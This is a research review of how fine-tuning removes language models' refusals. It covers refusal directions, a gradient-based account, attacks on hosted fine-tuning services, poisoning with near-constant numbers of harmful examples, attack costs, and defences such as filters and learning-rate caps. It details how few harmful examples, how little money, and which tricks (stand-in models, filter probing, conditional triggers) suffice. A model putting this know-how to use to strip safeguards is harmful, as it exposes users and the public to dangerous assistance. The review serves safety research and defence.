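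Other measurements suggest more internal damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful data turned the directions associated with harmfulness by 54.4 degrees on average. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which tests models after training on only ten harmful examples, also links lost refusals to drifting directions and distorted cones. These findings are compatible with disconnection, because fine-tuning shifted the models' representation of harm a long way without replacing it. Directions 54.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.58, whereas random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a similarity near zero.

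Refusal may depend on so few directions because of how models are currently trained. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models with two to nine billion weights to refuse through several directions at once. In each trained model, four to six directions could each push compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and two or three of those could each push it below 10%.

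### How one training example changes another answer

Neither explanation yet says why training on one harmful request should affect a different one. Let θ stand for the model's weights, π(y|x) for the probability that it gives answer y to request x, and η for the learning rate. One step of supervised fine-tuning on the pair (x, y) changes the weights in the direction that makes y more likely:

θ_new = θ + η · ∇log π(y|x)

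The gradient ∇log π(y|x) lists, for every weight, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of y. Now take another request x′ and a refusal r. To first order, meaning that terms in η² and higher are left out, the log-probability of the refusal changes by

Δlog π(r|x′) ≈ η · ⟨∇log π(r|x′), ∇log π(y|x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. The inner product is negative when, on balance, the changes that make y more likely make r less likely. If the two gradients have nothing to do with each other, it is close to zero. With a batch of examples, the effect is the average over the batch. (The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Qi and colleagues used a common optimizer that rescales the update to each weight, which makes the inner product a weighted one.)

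To see when the inner product is negative, suppose that the first token settles the matter and that the model can only refuse or comply. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Let the refusal margin m be the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. The probability of refusing is then p = 1/(1 + e^−m), and a training step on a compliant answer to x changes the margin on x′ by

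Δm(x′) ≈ −η · p(x) · ⟨∇m(x′), ∇m(x)⟩

Refusal of x′ therefore weakens whenever the refusals of x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way. This would happen if refusal depended on only a few directions. If requests for malware and requests for weapons trigger refusal through the same directions, their margins have similar gradients, so training that lowers one margin also lowers the other. This would explain why ten examples could weaken refusal of kinds of request that none of them contained.

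A model's knowledge has no comparable shared control. Each harmful example lowers the refusal margin, but it could make the model's answer to an unrelated chemistry question either better or worse, and over many examples these effects should largely cancel out. This is an inference from the formula. Researchers have measured gradient similarities of this kind in preference fine-tuning, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Arditi and colleagues compared refusal gradients with knowledge gradients.

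A toy example shows how suddenly refusals can disappear. A model with a refusal margin of 4 logits refuses about 98% of the time. If training lowers the margin by 4 logits, the model refuses half the time, and if training lowers it by 8, the model refuses only 2% of the time.

| Downward shift in the margin (logits) | Remaining margin | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
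| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | −2 | 12% |
| 8 | −4 | 2% |

The first two-logit shift away from refusal lowers the model's refusal rate by only ten percentage points, but the next two-logit shift lowers it by 38. A model that still refuses most harmful requests after fine-tuning may therefore be close to losing its refusals altogether.

The measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat roughly follow this pattern. If every answer not judged harmful counts as a refusal, success rates of 1.5%, 22.4%, 76.4% and 87.9% correspond to margins of 4.2, 1.2, −1.2 and −2.0. The margin falls by 2.9 logits over the first two updates, 2.4 over the next two and 0.8 over the last two. The formula predicts such a slowdown because p(x) shrinks as the model learns to comply with the training examples. But each success rate pools hundreds of requests with different margins, so the agreement is only suggestive.

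*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* directly measured the probability that a response would open with a refusal. In five models, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. This implies a shift of 2.7 to 5.9 logits in each model, similar to the shifts in the toy example.

Training on harmless examples weakened refusals in the experiments behind the Stanford HAI brief. Under the two-option model, it should have had little effect, because the language model already answers harmless requests and p(x) is therefore near zero. But a real language model chooses among thousands of opening tokens, and a harmless answer with an unfamiliar opening can still produce large gradients at the position where refusals begin.

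The shared control is also somewhat flexible. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers to requests with a particular feature and refusals of requests without it. The model then gave harmful answers to 90.9% of harmful requests when the feature was present and 7.6% when it was absent. The refusals in the data raised the margin again for requests without the feature, and the model learned to separate the two cases.

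### From open models to hosted ones

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. Qi and colleagues took their measurements on models with about seven billion weights, and Joad and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion. The work on refusal directions extends to models with 72 billion, but Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for proprietary models. The survey by Li and colleagues gives reason for that caution, because in its tests under uniform conditions, attack success varied greatly between models and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on earlier models but were much less effective on recent open ones.

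For closed models, the evidence is limited to behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini answered fewer harmful requests than fine-tuned open models did. As with the open models, their answers could still be more toxic than the original model's. One version, trained on an ordinary instruction dataset, answered a test request with a death threat. If fine-tuning changed only the opening words of an answer, the rest should not have become more toxic. But toxicity may have risen only because the fine-tuned model answered more of the provocative requests, so this is weak evidence of a deeper change.

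It is also unclear what shallow safety training would mean in a reasoning model, where the decision to refuse may come during a long passage of reasoning instead of in the first words of the answer. The first-order relation still applies, because it holds for any model trained by small gradient steps. But its prediction depends on the size of the inner product, which only someone with access to the weights can compute.

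## What an attacker loses without the weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the gradient of any answer, read the model's activations and edit its weights directly. A customer of a fine-tuning service can do none of these things. In their 2025 jailbreak study, Li and colleagues also assume that the customer does not know the model's architecture or training algorithm. The table compares the two kinds of access.

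| | With the weights | Through a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | The attacker can read and edit them | Hidden |
| Gradients | The attacker can compute them for any example | Hidden, though the provider computes and applies them |
| Training algorithm | The attacker chooses it | The provider chooses it and may add defences |
| Training settings | All open to choice | A few, within limits |
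| Checks on the data | None | The provider's, with unidentified filters |
| Finished model | The attacker keeps a copy | It stays on the provider's servers |

An attacker who has the weights can remove safety training without fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from open models with a change equivalent to a small edit of the weights, which no customer can make through a fine-tuning service. The survey by Li and colleagues describes another method, which uses about 15 examples to edit the weights so that the model behaves differently under a chosen condition. An attacker with the weights can also test every attempt in private and keep the result permanently, whereas a provider can shut down a model fine-tuned through its service or filter its answers.

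### Attacks that need gradients

Someone who can compute gradients can predict which training examples will weaken refusals most. This is useful when the provider's check would reject openly harmful examples, because some harmless-looking examples may still move the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones.

Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of Virus, a published attack that optimizes training data to pass a filter while preserving the data's effect on the weights. Virus needs the model's gradients and logits, so they conclude that it is not suited to attacking a commercial service. An attacker could compute gradients on an open model instead, but Li and colleagues did not test whether examples chosen this way would work on a closed one.

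An attacker whose harmful examples get past the check doesn't need to compute gradients, because the provider's training code computes them and updates the weights. The attacker also doesn't need to know where refusal is in the model, because most harmful examples should weaken it even if they aren't carefully chosen.

### What the service reports during training

Fine-tuning services typically report the training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers in the data. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that these figures can leak information about the original model's probabilities.

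Researchers used information leaked by a fine-tuning interface to optimize prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's model will read. The optimized instructions succeeded 65% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 82% on Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 28% and 43% before optimization. The experiment did not remove any safety training, but it shows that a fine-tuning interface can reveal more about a model than the model's answers do.

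Google responded in April 2025 by limiting the settings customers could choose, so that they could no longer match the reported losses to individual examples. The change applied to Google's simpler interface for developers, which has since stopped offering fine-tuning, and Labunets and colleagues could not recheck the limits on Google Cloud. OpenAI had also begun to enforce a stricter limit on the learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers did not know why. None of the changes they describe removed the loss figures, which legitimate customers need to see whether training is working.

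### FAR.AI's tests of closed models

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested whether keeping a model's weights closed protects its refusals in practice (*Illusory Safety*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model.

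The answers were scored with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests with a judge model that checks whether each answer is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and convincing it is. The combined score, from 0 to 1, is stricter than a simple attack success rate because vague answers score low even when they aren't refusals. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 0.06, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored above 0.8 and seldom refused.

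The comparison between open and closed models is only rough, because they were fine-tuned on different data. The open model was trained on 1,500 harmful examples, Gemini on 5,000, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on 100 each. This difference makes the result worse for the closed models, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku lost their refusals after far fewer harmful examples than the open model.

The open model was also the only one of the four that reasons before it answers, but this did not protect it. One version scored above 0.93 and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse, which the judge did not detect. The researchers therefore read answers from the version behind their main result. Those answers were typically detailed, and some still included reasoning.

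Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI tested more models in a later paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They ran their full set of tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The strongest of their attacks brought all seven to 0.8 or more, close to the maximum score. Weaker variants left more of the safety training in place. For example, GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 after they trained it on harmful answers without further changes. GPT-4, an older model that they tested less fully, still refused 52% of requests after one of the stronger attacks, run with a smaller share of harmful data.

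Fine-tuning was much more effective for the attacker than prompting. Three published prompt-based attacks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models tested, although the researchers ran each attack only once, and some of these attacks work better when repeated. Fine-tuning also did little harm to utility. On a sample of 570 MMLU exam questions, three of the four OpenAI models scored about the same after the strongest fine-tuning attacks as before, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some accuracy.

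OpenAI and AWS (which hosted Claude 3 Haiku) screened the training data during these tests, but Google Cloud did not. Murphy and colleagues found that attacks published in 2023 no longer worked against the screening, so providers' checks had improved, though not enough to stop the new attacks.

In several cases, the newer models tested were more vulnerable than the older ones. But all of these models now belong to earlier generations, and the newest, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

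### Whether results from open models carry over

Researchers often use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one, and an attacker could do the same to rehearse an attack. Li and colleagues (2025) allow a fairly direct comparison because they used the same general attack on three open models with about seven billion weights each and on four OpenAI models. They counted a HEx-PHI request if at least one of five answers was fully harmful and free of artefacts from the training data. They counted 90% to 97% of requests for the open models, trained without any added defence, and 96% to 97% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions.

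So the results on the open models correctly predicted that the closed ones could lose their refusals. But because the results were so close to 100%, the comparison could hide large differences in how much training each model needed.

More detailed findings carry over less well between open and closed models. Murphy and colleagues found that training in conditional behaviour generally made closed models' answers more harmful than training on harmful examples alone did, and one form of this training at least doubled GPT-4o's harmfulness score. The effect was inconsistent on two open models with eight billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that it may depend on how capable a model is.

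Tests on a small stand-in can also miss a weakness altogether. Earlier studies reported that conditional behaviour trained in one language carried over almost perfectly to others in larger models. Li and colleagues, who wrote the fine-tuning survey, tested this on open models with one to four billion weights and found that the behaviour did not carry over at all. A provider that tested its defences only on models of that size could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

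A stand-in is more useful if it is closely related to the target. The prompt injections that Labunets and colleagues optimized on one version of Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 88% of the time on another version, but only 56% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash. *One Leak Away* (2025), a study of prompt-based attacks on fine-tuned models, considers an attacker with an even closer stand-in, the public model from which the target was made. It reports that attacks prepared without such a model or any access to the target often have limited effect.

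If a service fine-tunes an open-weight model, as AWS does with gpt-oss-120b, an attacker can download the same weights and test the attack on them first. Only the service's training code and checks remain hidden.

### Which missing knowledge matters

The results on closed models suggest that hiding the weights, activations and architecture does little to stop an attacker from removing safety training. Access to them matters for editing the model directly, but the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worked without it.

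Limited control over training settings matters somewhat more. Murphy and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the share of harmful data on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Every attack had little effect when all three were low and close to the maximum effect when all three were high, so the choice of attack mattered only at intermediate values. Someone with full control can therefore make up for a weak attack by raising these values, while a customer may need a stronger attack. Attacks that use only harmless data seem to depend more on the settings. The survey by Li and colleagues describes one such attack, from *Attack via Overfitting*, as sensitive to the settings, although it worked on both open and closed models.

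It is harder to judge how much an attacker loses by not knowing the training algorithm. In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, attack success rates on open models were between 81% and 99% even when the simulated provider used one of two defensive training methods. The attacker was assumed not to know the provider's methods, but the researchers designed their data with published defences of this kind in mind. Their results therefore show that secrecy does little to protect a provider that uses a well-known defence. An unpublished defence might work better, at least until attackers learned about it by trial and error.

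Not knowing which data filter OpenAI used caused the researchers the most trouble. In early experiments, OpenAI's filter blocked data that had mostly passed the models they used as stand-in filters. Small differences between filters matter because OpenAI rejects an entire job if it flags a single example. If each example accepted by a stand-in filter had a 99% chance of passing the real one, independently of the others, the chance that all of 500 examples would pass is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For an even chance, each example would need about a 99.9% chance of passing.

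This obstacle delayed the attack but did not stop it. After extensive experimentation, Li and colleagues tailored the data to each target model, and OpenAI accepted every dataset. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to between 98% and 99.5% of AdvBench requests when the input contained the triggering feature, and to about 2% when it did not. The models' scores on ARC's harder questions did not change.

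Hiding the filter works best if the provider also limits how often a customer can submit jobs, because an attacker learns something about the filter from each acceptance or rejection. Reviewing or suspending accounts after several rejections would make this probing much harder, but it would also inconvenience honest customers whose data the filter had flagged by mistake.

How much protection hiding gradients provides also depends on the filter. While attackers can still disguise some harmful examples and get them into training, they have little need to choose data by its gradients. If filters blocked nearly all of those examples, attackers would have to rely on ones that really are harmless, and would benefit much more from using gradients to calculate which of them weaken refusals.

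## How little data and money safety removal has taken

Very few harmful examples need to get past a provider's filter to remove a model's safety training. In the first measurements, in 2023, about ten were enough, and later studies haven't found that newer models need many more.

### The first measurements

The ten-example demonstration in the Stanford HAI brief comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own hardware, each time running five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They tested the models on 330 other requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

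| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Ten examples did almost as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training as 100 did. OpenAI's guide requires at least ten examples per job, so fewer might be enough to affect the model. Llama lost half of its refusals in five updates to its weights, because all ten examples fit into one batch.

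The number of epochs made little difference with 100 harmful examples, but it mattered much more with a set of ten examples that encouraged obedience without containing anything openly harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 7.3% of the test requests harmfully after three epochs on that set, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, none of this set off OpenAI's checks. They reported their results to OpenAI before publishing. By the time *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, the service was rejecting sets of 10 and 100 openly harmful examples for that model. It also rejected a set of 340 that another group had already used successfully against GPT-4.

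Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 2,269 harmless examples and 15 hostile answers about Hillary Clinton. The resulting model made strongly negative claims about her even when the question was neutral, which shows that a little data can bias a model on one subject. The experiment is often cited as removing GPT-4's safeguards with 15 harmful examples, but it didn't measure refusal, so it doesn't show that the model would also help with malware or weapons.

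Their other well-known figure, 100 harmless examples, does concern refusal. After training on these safe answers to sensitive questions, GPT-4 gave fully harmful answers to 71.2% of AdvBench requests, up from 0.8%. However, the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer with each request. Another version of GPT-4, trained on 11,000 harmless examples, gave harmful answers 80.8% of the time with this opening and 3.5% without it. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.7% on this test, compared with 1.8% on Qi and colleagues' test, so the two papers' results are not comparable.

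### Larger models learn faster

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, asked whether larger models are harder to corrupt. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples. Each set contained 0 to 100 harmful examples, and the rest were passages from books. They scored the models with StrongREJECT before and after fine-tuning.

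Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same data. After five epochs, the fitted trend implies that a model with ten times as many weights gains about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale (assuming the researchers used natural logarithms). Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions appeared less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal was real at about 96%, but they note that the smallest Gemma 2 model may just have been unusually easy to corrupt.

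They also ran the experiment on four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful. OpenAI tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled them, but it did not apply this check to the two older models. The check was an improvement on 2023, although a modified version of the data got past it and produced a GPT-4o that refused only 4% of harmful requests.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

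Bowen and colleagues used 5,000 examples in every dataset, so the number of harmful examples and their share of the data rose together, and the results cannot show which of the two matters. The difference affects an attacker who wants to hide harmful examples in a larger dataset. Suppose that 50 are enough in a dataset of 1,000, where they make up 5%. In a dataset of 100,000, the attacker would need 5,000 if the share matters, but still only 50, or 0.05% of the data, if the number matters.

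The first-order formula for the refusal margin gives a reason to expect that the number matters. Let H be the number of harmful examples, E the number of epochs, B the batch size and η the learning rate, and let g be the average effect of one harmful example on the refusal margin. An update averages over its batch, so each harmful example lowers the margin by about ηg/B every time training reaches it. Over the whole job, the margin falls by about

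η · E · H · g / B

The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. Adding harmless examples adds more updates but does not weaken the updates that contain harmful examples. This argument assumes that harmless examples do not affect refusal and that g stays constant, and neither is exactly true.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned samples and their share of the training data separately. Most of their work concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which customers of a fine-tuning service cannot influence. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model was trained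 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

Souly and colleagues then repeated the comparison for fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the input had a particular feature, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate depended mainly on the number of harmful examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service, followed the same pattern but needed more harmful examples than Llama. They could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish its training method.

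In a simpler test, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German on cue. It took between 50 and 90 examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarised these results with a fitted formula for the success rate R, where N is the size of the dataset and H is now the number of examples that teach the switch:

R = (2/N)^(0.9^H)

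Solving for H shows how slowly the requirement grows:

H = ln[ln(N/2) / ln(1/R)] / ln(1/0.9)

Raising N from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies ln(N/2) by about 1.74, which adds roughly five examples to H. The true figure could be anywhere from three to eleven, because the published constant of 0.9 is rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well.

These experiments all trained conditional behaviour. The refusal experiments paired each harmful example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the feature, and these refusals presumably weakened the attack. An attacker who wants to remove refusal altogether doesn't need them, and may need fewer harmful examples. Murphy and colleagues report that as few as ten harmful examples among 5,000 could remove almost all refusals in tests on open models with about eight billion weights.

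The order of the examples matters as well as the number of harmful ones. When Souly and colleagues put all the harmful examples at the start of the data, training on many clean examples afterwards gradually reduced the success rate to almost zero. Harmless data can evidently affect refusal if there are enough of them and they come last.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) is a direct counterexample. It trained Gemma 3 to mention a chosen subject more often and found that success followed the share of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. But that attack needed thousands of examples because each probably carried only a faint signal, whereas one harmful answer pushes strongly against refusal. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues are closer evidence for safety removal,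 and they suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

### What a job costs

Services usually charge for every token the model trains on, so the cost of a job is the number of examples times their average length in tokens, times the number of epochs, times the price per token. Training on 100 examples of 500 tokens each for three epochs uses 150,000 tokens, which costs $3.75 at GPT-4o's price of $25 per million.

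| Examples of 500 tokens | Tokens over three epochs | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,000 | $0.38 |
| 50 | 75,000 | $1.88 |
| 100 | 150,000 | $3.75 |
| 5,000 | 7,500,000 | $187.50 |

An attacker spends almost nothing on the harmful examples and most of the money on the harmless text mixed with them, because the provider charges the same rate for both. For most models, Murphy and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with a much larger amount of harmless data. Their jobs on closed models cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours each. Their attack on GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of a researcher's time and less than an hour in total.

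These figures leave out failed jobs and the work of preparing data that will pass the provider's checks. Judging by Li and colleagues' experience, that work would probably cost an attacker today far more than the training.

### Whether quotas can prevent it

A minimum job size does not stop safety removal. An attacker who has 50 harmful examples and faces a minimum of 1,000 can add 950 harmless ones, and the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack would work about as well. A minimum can also hinder repairs. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) restored refusals in fine-tuned models by training them on a single safety example, but in one case had to submit ten because the interface required at least that many.

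A maximum number of training examples would have to be very low to prevent safety removal. OpenAI recommends that customers start with 50 examples, and 50 harmful ones were enough to remove most of the refusals from both models that Qi and colleagues tested. A job with 50 examples costs less than $2 at GPT-4o's price, so any spending limit that lets an honest customer try the service also lets an attacker remove the model's refusals. A limit of $20 per month, for example, would at least rule out the 5,000-example job in the table and stop attackers from hiding a few harmful examples in that much harmless text, but it would also rule out most serious commercial uses.

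Caps on training settings have more effect. According to the first-order formula, the provider can reduce the damage from a given set of harmful examples by lowering the learning rate or the number of epochs. In the language-switching test, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. The formula predicts 320, so it overestimates the protection from a low learning rate, but it is right that lowering the rate helps.

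*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) found an even sharper effect of learning rate in an experiment on corrupting a model's behaviour on particular tasks rather than removing refusal. With the same poisoned data, 16 of 36 attacks succeeded at the higher of two learning rates and none of 36 at the lower. Using more poisoned data made little difference at the higher rate, where seven of 18 attacks succeeded with the smaller amount and nine of 18 with the larger.

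A provider can't keep lowering the learning rate, because honest customers also need the model to learn from their examples. Fixing every setting at an ordinary value wouldn't prevent attacks either. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI let them choose only the number of epochs, and five epochs on ten examples were enough to remove its safety training.

Capping the learning rate so that an attacker needs 90 examples instead of 20 adds only $2.63 to the bill in the cost example. The cap helps mainly by making the data filter more effective, since a larger set is more likely to contain an example that gets the whole job rejected. If each harmful example has an independent 99% chance of passing, a set of 20 gets through about 82% of the time, but a set of 90 only about 40% of the time. With a 95% chance per example, the figures are 36% and 1%. So the cap is worth having if the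 filter is already fairly good, but adds very little protection if the attacker's data pass almost every time.

Limits on the number of jobs would work in a similar way. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt. Five attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 92% and, with 100 examples in each, cost $18.75 in total. If a provider allowed one job per week, those attempts would take a month instead of an afternoon, and the provider would have time to notice a suspicious series of uploads. Attackers could open more accounts, so the limit would need to apply to verified customers.

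### What a larger budget still buys

More data makes an attack more reliable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained conditional behaviour into small adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, three times at each number. The average success rate was 31% with 15 examples, 73% with 20, and above 90% at the top of the range. In between, the outcome depended heavily on which examples the researchers happened to draw, and with 22 examples some adapters learned the behaviour well while others did not. An attacker in that range could remove most of the risk of failure by adding a few more examples.

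A larger share of harmful data can also make the removal more complete. Murphy and colleagues compared a mostly harmless dataset with an entirely harmful one on Google Cloud's unscreened service. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 50 points higher on a 100-point harmfulness scale after training on the entirely harmful dataset than after training on the mostly harmless one. The difference was only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the mostly harmless dataset had already removed most of its refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, training on 500 harmful examples brought the success rate to between 98.5% and 99.1% on all the models tested.

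It is less clear whether spending more money preserves a model's utility. Souly and colleagues tested one Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Its accuracy on ARC's harder questions fell from 84% to 54%. But a model trained on 1,000 examples with none poisoned fell further, to 41%, so the poisoned examples did not cause the drop. Part of the drop came from the format, because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models had trouble answering with a letter. The poisoned model also refused 39% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 6% before training, while the model trained without poisoned examples refused 29%.

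Souly and colleagues suspect that better harmless data would have prevented the loss of ability. If so, an attacker who wants a compliant and competent model would probably need to spend most of the budget on harmless data, as an honest customer would. Stronger models may not require this spending, since most of those that Murphy and colleagues checked kept their abilities after training on cheap, generic text.

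## Safety loss from harmless data and from the training objective

A customer can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. A company might fine-tune a model to answer questions about its products, put it on a public website, and only later discover that visitors can get help with fraud from it. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, because harmless examples pass a check on the content of the training data.

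### Accidental loss among ordinary customers

Since Qi and colleagues reported accidental safety loss in 2023, other researchers have found it after training on the kinds of data businesses use. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on maths problems, sentiment classification or code. *SafeCOMM* (2025) studies the same problem in models adapted for the telecommunications industry. Li and colleagues ran their own tests for their survey and confirmed that harmless examples alone can compromise safety-trained models.

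These experiments don't show how often customers cause such a loss in practice. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closer, with tests of Llama and Qwen models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Most did worse overall than the models they came from. Across both families, the largest loss was in general ability, at about nine points. On over-refusal, every fine-tuned Qwen model got worse, by 20.1 points on average, while the Llama models improved slightly on average. A customer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will make a model refuse less, and it may make the model refuse more harmless requests.

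### Which harmless data do most damage

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) compared different kinds of harmless data by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. The harmless examples in the table came from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 scored the trained models' answers to the AdvBench requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The rates for trained models are averages over five runs.

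| 100 training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% |
| Random harmless examples | 13.0% |
| Harmless lists | 39.4% |
| Harmless maths | 56.3% |
| Random harmless examples with answers in list form | 55.5% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The same harmless answers did about four times as much damage to the model's safety when written as lists, so the form of an answer can matter more than its subject. He and colleagues suggest that training on lists makes the model begin with a list item when it would otherwise have begun with an apology. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer.

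Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that training on answers of fewer than four tokens also did unusual damage to safety. Such data are of limited use to an attacker, because the trained model tends to answer harmful requests in a word or two. But honest customers often use answers this short, for example when they train a model to sort emails into categories or label reviews as positive or negative.

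Researchers have proposed several other explanations for the loss. *Unforgotten Safety* treats it as forgetting, in which new training overwrites old. Forgetting alone cannot easily explain the result with lists, since a model trained on the same material in a different layout should forget a similar amount. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) reports that the directions in which training improves a useful task overlap with those that affect safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the route by which a model turns a harmful request into a refusal, which would also explain why refusal is easy to restore. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites the idea that a fine-tuned model reverts towards its behaviour before safety training because pretraining used much more data than safety training did.

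Gradients explain part of the difference between datasets. He and colleagues found that the gradients of list examples pointed slightly in the same direction as those of harmful examples (cosine similarity 0.05), while those of random examples pointed slightly the other way (−0.04). But random examples still raised the success rate from 0% to 13%, so gradient similarity at the start of training does not fully predict the effect of fine-tuning.

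Both groups also searched harmless datasets for the examples that weaken refusal most. Fine-tuning on the 100 most damaging Alpaca examples that He and colleagues found gave a success rate of 71.0%, slightly above the rate for openly harmful examples. Their search requires a model's weights, but examples found with one model also worked on others. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on examples found with Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. An attacker could therefore find examples with an open-weight model and use them to fine-tune a hosted one, although both groups report this transfer only between open-weight models.

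Two groups report different results for ordinary, unselected data. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, its average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.13. Training on the whole dataset raised it only to 1.38, whereas He and colleagues measured 2.5 after training the same model on the same dataset. The two groups used different test requests and judges, which may account for some of the gap.

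### How much depends on training settings

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data does not always harm safety, and that when it does, poor training settings are often the cause. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of training steps reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%.

The researchers counted unsafe answers by matching keywords, which can overstate harm. In the test by He and colleagues with random Alpaca examples, the success rate was 18.7% by keyword matching and 13.0% by the judge model. But the researchers used the same method to get both the 16% and the 5%, so the improvement is probably real even if both figures are somewhat too high.

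Guan and colleagues found that their selected examples damaged safety more as the learning rate rose, until the effect levelled off. When they mixed a few of these examples into a larger harmless dataset, small batches made the damage worse, so they warn that customers with little computing power may face greater risks. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, also argue against a fundamental trade-off. Their method estimates the risk to safety throughout training and restricts the updates accordingly. At a hosted service, only the provider could run this method. In models with three to eight billion weights, it preserved both refusals and task performance.

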